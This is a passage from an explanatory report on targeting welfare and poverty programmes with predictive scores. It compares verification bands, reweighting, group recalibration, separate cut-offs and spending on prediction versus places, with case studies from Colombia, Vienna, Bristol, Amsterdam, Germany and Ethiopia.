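| Highest, 0.80–1 | 180 | 120 | 89 | 269 |
| Random | 100 | 200 | 175 | 275 |
| Just below the old cut-off, 0.50–0.70 | 120 | 180 | 164 | 284 |
| Centred on the old cut-off, 0.60–0.80 | 140 | 160 | 147 | 287 |
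| Best band, 0.65–0.85 | 150 | 150 | 139 | 289 |

Checking the households with the highest scores uses up visits on a group that is nearly all poor. If planners instead check those just below the old cut-off, households that score between 0.70 and 0.82 get neither a check nor a place.

The proof works by swapping cases. Suppose an agency pays a household with a score of 0.7 directly and checks one with a score of 0.8. If it swaps them, it still reaches 1.5 poor households on average but uses 1.7 places instead of 1.8, leaving 0.1 of a place for someone else. So everyone served directly should score at least as high as anyone checked.

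A second swap shows that the band of households to check should sit directly below the group served without a check. Moving a check from a household that scores 0.5 to one that scores 0.6 finds, on average, 0.1 more poor households. It also uses 0.1 more of a place, which comes from the lowest-scoring household served directly. If that household scores 0.85, taking 0.1 of its place means serving 0.085 fewer poor households, so the net gain is 0.015. The gain is positive whenever that household scores below 1, so planners should move the band up until no gap remains.

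Each further check adds less. In the example, the first check adds 0.21 of a correct payment and the 200th adds 0.12.

The theorem assumes that scores are true probabilities, that checks never err, and that there are fewer checks than places. It counts all poor households equally, so it gives no priority to the destitute. It also assumes the agency has every score before the first check. In a model where an agency fills positions one at a time, *Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (2026) finds that whenever there are more positions than checks, filling the current position without a check does as well as checking. The theorem also doesn't suit programmes that use scores to pick people for fraud investigations, because there the agency is rationing the checks themselves.

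### Mines in Colombia and incomes in the United States

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tested the band on two sets of records where the true status was already known. The first was demining records from Antioquia, the Colombian region with the most recorded landmine victims. *RELand* (Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) had divided 15 of its municipalities into squares 500 metres wide and marked those where demining teams had found mines. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues trained models on 14 municipalities and tested them on the fifteenth, Granada, where about 10% of the 773 squares were contaminated. They also set capacity at 10%, so precision and recall were about the same.

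With no checks, the best model's choices were right less than 40% of the time (the paper gives both 39% and 36.7%). With checks on 10% of squares, they were right 70% of the time. Simpler rules captured much of this gain: checking squares just below the cut-off gave 57%, and checking a band centred on it gave 63%. The 30% of choices that were still wrong matter more here than they would in a cash programme, because a missed mine can kill. The method can help decide where teams go first, but international standards still require a full inspection of suspected areas before anyone declares them safe.

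The second test used a 2018 census survey of 1.6 million Americans, with ten facts about each person and capacity to select 30% of them. Checking 30% of people raised the share of correct selections from 65% to 80%, while random checks raised it from 60% to 65%. The paper describes the task as finding people with low incomes, but its figures do not fit that description well. About 63% of the people in the data earned $50,000 or less, so random selection would have been right 63% of the time. The models probably predicted incomes above $50,000 instead. The test is therefore better evidence that checking helps than of how to find poor people.

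Simulations by Cortes-Gomez and colleagues suggest that checks help most where scores are least informative. With capacity to select 35% of people and check the same number, checks added almost nothing to precision when nearly all scores were close to 0 or 1. When everyone had a score of 0.5, checks raised precision from 50% to 75%.

### Splitting money between checks and places

An agency with one budget for both has to decide how many checks to buy. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues proved that it should serve someone directly when the score is above

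1 − (cost of a check ÷ cost of a place).

Paying a household with score *b* without checking it first wastes a place with probability 1 − *b*. A check prevents that waste, so it is worth making only if it costs less than 1 − *b* times the cost of a place.

In the worked example, a check costs $30 and a place costs $200, so the line is 0.85. The 200 checks and 300 places cost $66,000 in total. If the agency spent all of that on places, it could pay 330 households, 276 of them poor. When it buys checks too, it reaches 289 poor households. If a check costs $60, the line falls to 0.70 and only about 30 households are worth checking. If a check costs as much as a place, no households are worth checking. The agency also should not check anyone if it cannot afford to serve everyone above the line.

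### Buying information instead of an answer

Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2019) had already studied a more general case in *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition*, where a check improves the estimate without making it certain. Their approach can therefore be used for future outcomes, such as whether a borrower will repay.

In one example, a lender has $2,000 and 13 applicants. Each loan costs $400, and screening an applicant costs $50. Five applicants have credit histories, and a loan to any of them has an expected benefit of $750. The other eight have no credit history. Loans to them bring $500 on average, but about half would bring $1,000 and the rest nothing, and screening shows which. Without screening, the lender makes five loans to the applicants with histories, for a benefit of $3,750. If it screens the other eight, it can afford only four loans, but these bring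 $4,000.

An applicant is worth screening if the result could move their estimate across the cut-off. This can include someone well below the cut-off if the agency knows little about them, but may exclude someone just below it if a check would reveal nothing new. The method tries every possible cut-off, finds the best applicants to screen for each one, and keeps the best combination. To use it, an agency needs to know in advance how much screening tends to reveal, which it could learn by screening a small random sample.

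The planner can also require a minimum benefit for one group. In a simulation with 1,000 German credit records, the lender had no individual information about people who did not own their homes unless it paid $100 to screen them. When the lender had to provide at least $50,000 of benefit to that group, total benefit was $102,000 without screening and $119,000 with it.

*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) applied a similar idea to urban and rural households. In a 2016 survey of 70,305 Mexican households, poverty was easier to predict in urban areas than in rural ones. The researchers could equalize both the false positive rates and the miss rates of the two groups by asking them different numbers of questions. They assumed that every question cost the same and left out the cost of reaching a household.

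### Groups with weaker scores

None of these studies tested the checking band separately on urban and rural people. But the theorem covers any mix of scores, so its equations also apply when one group's scores bunch near the average.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 city households have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 1,000 village households have scores spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. Half of each group is poor. The agency has 600 places and can check 400 households, so under the equations it should serve everyone who scores above 0.69 and check those who score between 0.57 and 0.69.

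| | City | Villages |
|---|---|---|
| Places without checks | 386 | 214 |
| Poor households reached without checks | 311 | 141 |
| Households checked | 114 | 286 |
| Places with checks | 386 | 214 |
| Poor households reached with checks | 336 | 204 |

Villages get 72% of the checks because so many of their scores lie close to the cut-off. Recall rises from 28% to 41% in villages and from 62% to 67% in the city.

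With less capacity, the band can miss villages altogether. If the agency had 200 places and 100 checks, it would check households scoring between 0.78 and 0.88, but no village household scores above 0.7. To reach villages, a planner would have to reserve checks for them or set a minimum benefit as in the German simulation.

Checks in remote places also cost more, as survey interviews do. England's formula for funding councils allows for longer journeys, according to the government's *Area Cost Adjustment technical note* of February 2026. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues assumed one price for every check, but their reasoning also works with two prices. In the $66,000 example, the last $200 reaches about 0.81 of a poor household. If a village check cost $37.50, checking a household with a score of 0.81 and paying it if it was poor would also cost $200 on average, so the check would gain nothing.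 At any higher price, an agency trying to reach the most poor people for its money would make no village checks, at least if villages were a small part of the population. A modest difference in travel costs could therefore cancel the advantage in the table.

The band is least reliable when the scores are wrong for a group. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues warn that errors in the model may shift the band away from its best position, and leave the size of the effect to future work. Suppose village scores in the first worked example were all 0.2 too low. The agency would visit village households whose true risk was 0.85 or more, which it should pay without a visit, and would turn away those with a true risk between 0.65 and 0.85, which it should check. The agency could detect the error from the results, because about 92% of the checked village households would be poor when their scores averaged 0.72.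 But it would learn nothing from these checks about households far below the band, so it would also need some random checks there, like those that correct fraud records.

Staff who choose which cases to look into may add errors of their own. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025) compared two settings. In the first, evaluators had to look at individual information and the groups did not differ. In the second, looking was optional and the groups did differ. Evaluators correctly identified strong candidates from groups expected to perform less well 16 percentage points more often in the first setting. Because both conditions changed at once, the gain can't all be attributed to compulsory checking.

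Indonesia's statistics office acknowledged a 23% error rate in the model that estimates household spending for the national welfare registry, as Khalisha (2026) reports in *Social aid exclusion errors spur call for bigger data registry budget*. In August 2026, after the case had attracted public attention, the office checked and updated the record of a motor-pedicab driver in Yogyakarta who had jumped from the poorest tenth of the population to the second-richest, according to CNN Indonesia's *BPS Mutakhirkan Data Timbul, Tukang Bentor DIY yang Viral Ber-Desil 9* (2026). His score was so far from a cut-off for the poorest that checking only cases near it would have missed him, so an agency that checks those cases also needs a way for people to ask for a check.

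## Adjusting the model or its cut-offs

Instead of checking individual cases, an agency can adjust the whole system by changing how the model learns, how it scores a particular group, or where the cut-off lies. These adjustments cost little because they reuse data the agency already has. For the same reason, most of them don't help when the model cannot distinguish one villager from another. They move errors between groups, so planners need to know who gains and who loses.

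### Reweighting the training cases

The earliest adjustment gives some past cases more weight than others when the agency fits the model. The simplest version corrects a lopsided sample. If 15% of a survey's households are rural but 40% of the country's are, each rural household gets a weight of 40/15, or 2.7, and each urban household 60/85, or 0.7. A model that uses one formula for the whole country will then fit rural households better and urban ones slightly worse. The estimates also become less precise, since 1,000 households weighted this way carry about as much information as 670 drawn in the right proportions.

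Reweighting can also remove the link between a group and the outcome. In 2018, Austria's public employment service piloted AMAS, a system that estimated each job seeker's chance of finding work. People with an estimated chance above 66% of working at least 90 days in the next seven months went into a high-chance group with low priority for support. The country's data protection authority banned the system in 2020. Eva Achterhold led a 2025 study in which she, Kern and colleagues rebuilt the version for young adults from its published formula and tested it on 678 people under 25 who had registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014.

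In the training data, 40.3% of job seekers were women and 34.0% of all job seekers found work. If sex and finding work were unrelated, women who found work would make up 40.3% × 34.0% = 13.7% of job seekers. They made up 16.2%, so each of them gets a weight of 13.7/16.2, or 0.85. The same calculation gives the other weights.

| | Found work | Did not find work |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.85 | 1.10 |
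| Men | 1.15 | 0.94 |

In the raw data, 40% of the women and 30% of the men found work. In the weighted data, the rate is 34% for both, so a model fitted to the weighted data is less likely to use gender, or anything correlated with it, to predict who will find work.

To reweight past cases, the agency needs to know each one's group and outcome, but it doesn't need to know the group of the people it scores later. It also has to refit the model, so Kern and colleagues could reweight a regression of their own but not the finished AMAS formula. Reweighting is risky because the original difference between groups may be real. If 40% of villagers and 20% of city residents are poor, weights that make poverty look equally common will make the model understate rural need. This kind of reweighting suits cases where the difference comes from the records, for example because inspectors checked one group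 too often.

### Separate and location-aware models

An agency can also let an input, such as owning a bicycle, count differently in villages and cities. Because fully separate models can raise errors in every group, as Chen and colleagues found, a common compromise is partial pooling, which moves each area's weight part of the way from the national estimate to the local one:

weight = national + k × (local − national), with k = D²/(D² + S²).

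D is the typical true difference between areas, and S is the standard error of the local estimate. Suppose owning a bicycle is associated with $5 more consumption a month in national data and $25 more in a sample of 100 rural households, where the estimate has a standard error of $15. If areas typically differ by $10, k is 0.31 and the rural weight is $11. With 900 rural households, the standard error drops to $5, k rises to 0.8 and the weight becomes $21. The formula gives the local estimate more influence as the local sample grows.

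*Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* tests fully separate models in Indonesia, using about 1.5 million survey records from 2016 to 2020 and counting the poorest 40% of households as poor. It groups neighbouring districts into 4, 6 or 12 blocks and fits a model to each. It reports that this cut the exclusion error from 28% to 20%. But the 28% comes from a linear regression and the 20% from naive Bayes, a different kind of model that treats each fact about a household as independent evidence of poverty.

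| Model | Exclusion error, one national model | Exclusion error, 12 blocks | Inclusion error, one national model | Inclusion error, 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 28.2% | 28.2% | 28.2% | 32.1% |
| Gradient boosting | 31.5% | 28.5% | 31.5% | 32.4% |
| Naive Bayes | 28.8% | 20.1% | 43.5% | 43.5% |

Based on the naive Bayes figures, the programme would select roughly 141 households for every 100 poor ones, compared with 100 under the national linear regression. The 141 amounts to about 57% of the population. Most programmes could not afford the extra places, and a fair comparison would give both models the same number. Separate models did help naive Bayes, which found more of the poor with no loss of precision, but its inclusion error had been the highest of all the national models. Linear regression became worse, with the same exclusion error and more inclusion errors.

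A shortage of cases cannot explain this, because the researchers trained on a fifth of the records, or about 25,000 per block even with 12 blocks. Exclusion errors generally remained higher in rural districts than in urban ones, although they were only 10–20% in the rural districts of two eastern provinces, Nusa Tenggara Barat and Nusa Tenggara Timur. With data up to 2021, the lowest exclusion error fell only from 27% to 24%.

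### Shifting a group's scores

After the model produces its scores, the agency can shift all of a group's scores by the same amount. In the earlier example, the average villager scored 0.58 instead of 1, so adding 0.42 to every village score corrects the average. The villagers stay in the same order, so the shift does not fix errors in how the model ranked them.

*Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* tests this correction in all ten countries it covers. The researchers measured how far the average prediction differed from the truth in the training data, separately for urban and rural places, then applied the two corrections to the test places. Overall accuracy hardly changed, with R² rising by at most 0.02.

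The correction moved aid towards rural places in every country. This often helped where the maps had overestimated rural wealth and rural places had received too little aid. In the Philippines and the United States, where rural places were already getting too much, the correction could increase the excess. In Mexico, it turned a small shortfall in the rural share into an excess.

The correction raises every city score, including those of poor neighbourhoods that the maps already rated too rich. This probably explains the harm in the Philippines and the United States.

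A finer version corrects each band of scores separately. In COMPAS, women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five, so this version would lower a woman's seven to a five. It needs enough cases with known outcomes in every band.

### Groups that overlap

Correcting scores for villages and for women separately does not guarantee correct scores for women in villages. Suppose 1,000 households all have a score of 0.3. This table divides them into four groups of 250 and shows the share of each group that is truly poor.

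| | Village | City |
|---|---|---|
| Headed by a woman | 50% | 10% |
| Headed by a man | 10% | 50% |

The average is 30% in villages, in cities, among households headed by women and among households headed by men. An auditor who checked those four groups would find the scores perfectly calibrated, even though every household's score is wrong by 20 percentage points.

Multicalibration is a procedure from computer science for doing this. The planner lists the groups that matter, including their overlaps. A program finds the group and score band with the largest gap between predicted and observed rates, then shifts those scores to close it. It then searches again, because the shift can open a gap in another group. Correcting a gap of size d in a group that makes up a share s of the population lowers the average squared error by s × d². In the table, each of the four corrections lowers it by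 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the search must end.

The procedure needs a lot of data. Measuring one rate to within 5 percentage points can take about 400 cases, so eight non-overlapping groups and ten score bands would require up to 32,000 cases with known outcomes. The survey behind the Ethiopian simulation had 4,694 households. A planner with a survey of that size has to choose a few groups or use very wide bands. With too few cases, the program would correct for chance differences and make the scores worse.

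### Separate cut-offs

The last adjustment gives each group its own cut-off without changing the scores. In the earlier example of equally needy cities and villages, a common cut-off of 0.76 selected 17% of city residents and 3% of villagers. With the same number of places, cut-offs of 1.03 in cities and 0.51 in villages select 10% of each group.

| | City recall, neediest tenth | Village recall, neediest tenth | Recall overall | Average need of those selected |
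|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cut-off | 74% | 10% | 42% | 1.15 |
| Separate cut-offs | 56% | 27% | 41% | 1.05 |

Villagers in the neediest tenth are now almost three times as likely to get help, and the programme still reaches nearly as many of the neediest people overall. But village recall is still only half of city recall, because the model ranks villagers poorly. Separate cut-offs also mean that a villager with a score of 0.6 gets a place while a city resident with a score of 1.0 does not, even though the city resident's predicted need is higher. Whether the law allows this is a separate question.

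The poverty map researchers also tested separate cut-offs for each group. They used the training surveys to estimate what share of aid each group should get, then selected the places predicted to be poorest within each group until they had filled that share. In all ten countries, the resulting split between urban and rural places was statistically indistinguishable from the split that true wealth would have produced. This result is close to guaranteed, because the method sets the same split that the test measures, and it does not show that the right villages got the aid.

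To set such cut-offs, a planner needs to know each group's share of the poor. Surveys can supply this because they measure group totals well. A random sample of 400 poor households gives the rural share to within about 5 percentage points, though clustered interviews widen the margin. The shares go out of date, so if poverty moves to the cities after a survey, villages keep the same share of places until the next one.

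When the researchers had to predict whether a place was urban, shifting the averages brought no significant improvement to the poverty maps in most countries, and separate cut-offs brought none. The images predicted urban status well, with AUCs between 0.79 in Mexico and 0.99 in the United States. The researchers suggest that predicted urban status adds little because it comes from the same images as the wealth prediction, which already reflects how built-up a place is.

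A cash programme that records addresses can avoid this problem if it decides how to classify small towns. The problem is harder to avoid when agencies do not record who belongs to a group, as with ethnic minorities in many countries.

### Comparing the corrections in Vienna

In the AMAS study, Kern and colleagues tried several corrections on the same people. The original formula misclassified 33% of them. A rule that put nobody in the high-chance group would have had about the same error rate, since roughly two-thirds of the test group did not find work. Only half of the people the formula placed in the high-chance group found a job, although the employment service had reported 73%.

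A person the model wrongly places in the high-chance group needs support but has low priority for it. The table shows how often this happened to people who did not find work. The figures for men and women are approximate because they are calculated from the study's overall rates and gaps.

| Model | Accuracy | Men wrongly placed | Women wrongly placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMAS formula | 67% | 0% | 19% |
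| AMAS with a cut-off for each gender | 64% | 10% | 14% |
| New regression | 69% | 5% | 28% |
| New regression, reweighted | 66% | 8% | 17% |
| New regression, inputs recoded to hide gender | 64% | 17% | 23% |
| New regression with a limit on how far scores may vary with gender | 66% | 13% | 13% |
| New regression with a cut-off for each gender | 65% | 16% | 19% |

Nearly everyone the AMAS formula wrongly placed was a woman. Young women in the sample found work more often than men, but the formula exaggerated the difference. Kern and colleagues' own regression exaggerated it further.

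Kern and colleagues conclude that separate cut-offs performed best on their fairness measures because they nearly closed all the gaps at once. The result looks worse for job seekers. Applied to the AMAS formula, separate cut-offs lowered the rate for women by about 5 points and raised it for men by about 10. Precision in the high-chance group fell from 50% to 38%. Reweighting the new regression lowered the women's rate by 11 points and raised the men's by only 3, but it left a wider gap.

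The test group had only about 200 people, of whom roughly 50 were women who did not find work, so each of those women accounts for 2 percentage points of that group's error rate. The ranking of the corrections could easily change in a larger sample. The study also provides no evidence about rural job seekers, because everyone in the sample had registered in Vienna. The AMAS formula included the type of regional labour market, and people in four of the five types got lower predicted chances than those in the first.

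### Bristol: corrections that rarely worked

All these methods assume that the people an agency scores will resemble the cases used to train its model. Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, looked at how such methods perform on ordinary council data, which change from year to year. They predicted crime rates in the 34 wards of Bristol, in south-west England, from 2,481 records for 2016 to 2022. They compared the average error in wards with high and low shares of a given ethnic or religious group.

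The researchers tried four corrections: duplicating records from the smaller set of wards, blending pairs of records into new ones, adding random noise to the copies, and reweighting the records. With four kinds of model and four population groups, this gave 64 results for each way of splitting the data. When the models trained on data up to 2021 and predicted 2022, the gap narrowed by more than a quarter in only 3 of the 64 results. When the test records came at random from all years, it did so in 6. Some corrections widened the gap. For wards with a high or low share of Chinese residents, adding noise increased a neural network's gap from 13 to 24 crimes per 1,000 people.

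Bo and colleagues blame the data. More than half of the inputs shifted significantly between 2016 and 2022. Free school meals, one of the inputs, became more common after the government changed eligibility rules in 2018, and crime fell during pandemic lockdowns. Figures on ethnicity and religion came from the 2021 census, whatever the year of the crime record. Leaving ethnicity and religion out of the models barely changed the gaps, because other inputs, such as local jobs and school records, partly reflect both.

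The study also found that comparing wards on one characteristic can hide a gap. One model's error was almost the same in wards with high and low shares of African residents. But among the wards with high African shares, the error differed by an average of 4.5 crimes per 1,000 people between those with high and low shares of residents of a given religion. Among the other wards, the difference was 0.4.

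These results are weaker evidence against the methods than the title suggests. The study classed wards as "high" or "low" for each population group, splitting them at the midpoint between the group's lowest and highest share. Chinese residents made up 7.6% of the population in Central ward and less than 1% in most others, so the "high" wards may have been little more than the city centre, where crime is hard to predict for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. Reweighting cannot teach a model much about one or two wards. The study did not test group recalibration or separate cut-offs.

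### Amsterdam: a correction that reversed

Amsterdam tested a corrected model, Smart Check, on real welfare applicants. The city built it to pick applications for investigation, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It used 15 inputs and left out gender, nationality and age. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model was trained on 3,400 past investigations.

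The city chose to equalize the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first version, tested on applications from 2021 and 2022, wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

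Amsterdam then reweighted the training data. Among applicants whose files had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others, and it did the opposite for applicants whose files had been in order. On the same kind of test data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The city listed equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms.

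Between June and August 2023, the city ran the model on live applications. The whole pilot covered nearly 1,600. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was hardly better than them at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

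Part of the failure has a simple explanation. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. When the rate differs so much between training and use, an agency can correct the scores with

true odds = model's odds × (odds in real use ÷ odds in the training data).

The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56, which is odds of 1.27 to 1. The odds in the training data were 1 to 1, but if the real rate was 7%, the real odds were 0.075 to 1. Correcting for this difference lowers the odds at the cut-off to 0.096 to 1. On these assumptions, the city was investigating people with as little as about a 9% chance of needing it. Lighthouse Reports says a higher cut-off would have fixed this.

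The reversal between groups is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. If the pilot had 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be a gap of 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the gap would be 6.6 points, which is clearly larger than chance would be likely to produce. The gaps in the first test, which were used to set the size of the correction, also had margins of error.

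The correction also made some disparities worse in the test data. Full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than others, fared worse after the reweighting, and the city had not checked for this. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew, as expected given the conflict between fairness measures. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not protect migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes.

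Unequal treatment continued after Amsterdam stopped the pilot, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers. Its own tests had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others.

### Fairness rules for predicted outcomes

An agency that applies a fairness rule when making decisions has to apply it to predictions, because it does not yet know the true outcomes. Osei (2026), in *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, studied how much unfairness remains after an agency applies such a rule.

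In the simplest case, a programme divides one unit of a benefit between two people from different groups. The model predicts that the whole unit would be worth $4 to the first person and $2 to the second. To equalise their predicted gains, the programme gives a third of the unit to the first person and two-thirds to the second, so each should gain $1.33. If the whole unit is really worth only $1 to the second person, that person gains $0.67, half as much as the first, though the programme's own figures still show equal gains.

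Osei then used census data on White and Black residents of California and Texas. The model predicted income without using race and explained about 41% of the variation. The simulated programme could serve 30% of people and favoured those with high predicted incomes, as a lender might. The rule required equal predicted benefit per head in both groups.

| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in true benefit with no rule | $19,112 | $16,357 |
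| Gap in true benefit with equal predicted benefit | $6,577 | $5,846 |
| Share of the gap that remained | 34% | 36% |

The rule therefore removed about two-thirds of the gap, and nobody could detect the rest from the predictions. Osei adds that more data would not remove the remaining gap. But the simulations behind that conclusion increased the number of people the programme scored while keeping the model's error fixed. In the same simulations, the gap shrank when predictions improved, and halving the error from a moderate level roughly halved the gap. Extra training cases would therefore help if they made the model more accurate.

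The size of the remaining gap also depends on calibration. If each group's true average outcome matches the score at every score, then equal predicted benefit means equal true benefit, apart from chance. Osei's model did not use race, so it could be right on average across everyone while overestimating one group's incomes and underestimating the other's. An agency that plans to equalize predicted outcomes should therefore recalibrate the scores by group first. Osei did not test this step, which would require the agency to know each person's group.

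### Who gains from equal errors

The usual objection to all these corrections is that they can make one group worse off without helping another, which philosophers call levelling down. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) found this in models trained to recognize features in photographs of faces. As the penalty for unequal accuracy between men and women increased, the gap narrowed, but accuracy also fell for the group that the model served worst.

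They attribute this to the models' flexibility. A large neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly, so a fairness penalty has hardly any errors there to even out. The gap between groups appears only on new cases, and the penalty can narrow it simply by making the model less accurate, since even a model that guesses at random has equal error rates.

In response, they propose judging a correction by the model's accuracy for the worst-served group on cases it has not seen, and giving that group more varied training data. They tested the use of more varied data by generating artificial photographs, and it was the only method they tried that improved accuracy for the disadvantaged groups.

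The objection is weaker for the simple formulas that most poverty programmes use. These fit no group perfectly even on the training data, so a correction can move errors from one group to another. When the number of places is fixed, any place a city resident loses under a separate cut-off goes to a villager, who may or may not be needier. In the earlier example, city recall fell by 18 points and village recall rose by 17.

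Levelling down is a greater risk when nothing limits the number of people selected. A fraud unit could equalize wrongful checks by checking more honest villagers, which would help nobody in the city. The AMAS formula with separate cut-offs came close to this. It wrongly placed about eight more men in the high-chance group, while the number of women wrongly placed there fell by only two or three.

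A planner can detect levelling down by comparing both each group's errors and the number of people selected before and after the correction. In the Vienna figures, for example, reweighting reduced wrongful placements overall from 13% to 11% of the people who did not find work, partly by placing fewer people in the high-chance group. The share of job seekers eligible for support rose from about 81% to 85%, and the employment service would have had to pay for the additional support.

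## Better prediction or more places

An agency can also reduce exclusion errors by serving more people, without changing its model. The planner has to decide whether the next dollar does more good spent on extra places or on more accurate scores.

### The prediction-access ratio

Perdomo proposed a way to compare the two in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023). The prediction-access ratio is the gain from a small increase in capacity divided by the gain from an equally small improvement in prediction. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, adapted it to programmes that try to find the neediest people. If V is recall, α is capacity, R² is the share of the variation in need that the model explains, and Δ is a small step, the ratio is

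[V(α + Δ, R²) − V(α, R²)] / [V(α, R² + Δ) − V(α, R²)].

The table applies this to an invented programme for the neediest fifth of a population. Need follows a bell curve, and the model explains 25% of the variation.

| Capacity | Chance that the next person in line is in the neediest fifth | Recall gained per extra point of capacity | Recall gained per extra point of R² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
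| 1% | 64% | 3.2 points | 0.06 points | 56 |
| 5% | 49% | 2.5 points | 0.24 points | 10 |
| 20% | 31% | 1.6 points | 0.57 points | 2.7 |
| 50% | 17% | 0.8 points | 0.57 points | 1.4 |

An extra place goes to the person just below the cut-off. When a programme serves few people, that person has a high score and is probably in need. Better prediction only changes who gets the existing places, so a programme with places for 1% of people can't reach more than 5% of the neediest fifth, however good its model is. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compared the gain from adding places with the gain from better prediction. They proved that the ratio of the first to the second grows without limit as capacity shrinks, provided the model explains some of the variation in need. They also found that adding places helps at least as much as better prediction in most realistic programmes with no more places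 than people in need. Better prediction helps more mainly when the model explains almost none of the variation, or when it is nearly perfect and the number of places matches the number of people in need.

Adding places is the better purchase if the cost of a point of capacity, divided by the cost of a point of R², is below the ratio of their benefits. In a country of a million households, a point of capacity is 10,000 places, which cost $1 million if each transfer is $100. At 5% capacity, improving prediction is then the better purchase only if a point of R² costs less than about $97,000. At 50% capacity, the limit is about $690,000.

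Recall ignores inclusion errors, so this version of the ratio suits programs that offer cash, training or other help. It would be a poor guide for fraud checks, where each extra check could fall on an honest person.

### Job seekers in Germany

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo tested the ratio on 553,980 unemployment spells that began between 2010 and 2015. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. To reach 75% of the job seekers at highest risk, the employment service would need capacity about 25 percentage points above the share at high risk. Since 15% become long-term unemployed, it would have to support about 40% of all job seekers.

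For a service that selected job seekers at random and could support at least a tenth of them, raising R² by ten points increased recall more than raising capacity by ten points. A first model is therefore worth building, but refining it brought smaller gains. A four-level decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper had recall only 1–8% lower than the full model, and the service could make up the difference with a few more places.

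In the same research group's 2026 study, which also contains the Ethiopian simulation, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compared five kinds of information in the German records: personal details, status just before unemployment, the last job, employment history, and history with the employment agency. Most of the gain came from the agency history, which covers earlier unemployment, benefits and support programmes. They had no cost figures for linking records, so they assumed that each kind of information cost as much as five points of capacity. On that assumption, the service should buy the most useful records first and then spend on places. Neither study reported results by region or nationality, although related models were less accurate for non-German men.

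### Cash and surveys in Ethiopia

In the Ethiopian simulation, the planner chooses between paying more households and surveying more households. Households the agency has not surveyed have no individual score. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite the World Bank's finding that the median registry in low- and middle-income countries covers 21% of households, with coverage ranging from under 1% in Belize to over 99% in Argentina.

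The simulation gives unsurveyed households the population's average score. Suppose a registry covers 210 of 1,000 households and about half of those, 105, look poorer than average. A programme with 50 places would give them all to registered households. With 200 places, it would pay the 105 and then hold a lottery for the remaining 95 places among the 790 unregistered households, each of which would have a 12% chance. The researchers also tried treating unsurveyed households as ineligible. Under that rule, the programme with 200 places would pay 200 of the 210 registered households, including most of the better-off ones.

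A more accurate model does nothing for poor households that are missing from the registry. If the registry covers 40% of city households and 10% of village households, and poor households are as likely to be on it as others in the same area, a programme that selects from it can reach at most 40% of the urban poor and 10% of the rural poor. In that case, the agency should survey more villages before it tries to improve the model.

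The researchers started from a typical programme that surveys 20% of households and has places for 5%. A survey costs $13 and a transfer $100, both adjusted for local prices, so adding places for another 1% of households costs about eight times as much as surveying another 1%. It also reaches about eight times as many additional households below the $3-a-day poverty line. If the goal is to reach as many of these households as possible, the starting programme was therefore already well balanced, and a growing budget should pay for more surveys and more places together.

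The answer changed when the researchers gave more weight to the poorest. They used a standard formula from economics in which a transfer of $100 to a household that consumes *w* dollars a year is worth

½ × [1/w² − 1/(w + 100)²].

By this measure, $100 is worth seven times as much to a household that consumes $500 a year as to one that consumes $1,000. Finding the very poorest households therefore matters much more than getting households across the poverty line, so the starting programme spent too little on surveys, and much of the first money should go to data.

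A third test let the size of the transfer vary while coverage stayed at 20%. Large payments to few households did the most good when the budget was small, and smaller payments to many households did the most good when it was large. Changing only the goal reversed the advice, so a planner should decide how much extra weight to give the poorest before asking which investment is better.

### When data pay for themselves

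*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) makes the strongest case for spending on information. It uses surveys from 34 countries, home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people, to work out the cheapest transfers that would cut extreme poverty to 1% in each country. The total is $211 billion a year if governments set payments using household characteristics, and 45% higher if they know only each household's region and whether it is urban or rural.

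In Togo, payments based on satellite images alone would cost 18% more than payments based on a household questionnaire. The questionnaire would cost an extra $16 million and save $272 million in transfers. Training on 90% of the available survey data instead of all of it had a smaller effect, raising costs by 1%. If making surveys 10% larger brought a similar gain, it would save about $3 billion a year worldwide and cost tens of millions of dollars.

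These results are compatible with a high prediction-access ratio in small programmes. Cutting poverty to 1% means reaching nearly every poor household, which takes a programme so large that each percentage point of wasted transfers costs far more than a survey. Most existing programmes are much smaller, so their planners can't assume a survey would bring the same return.

### Individuals or whole areas

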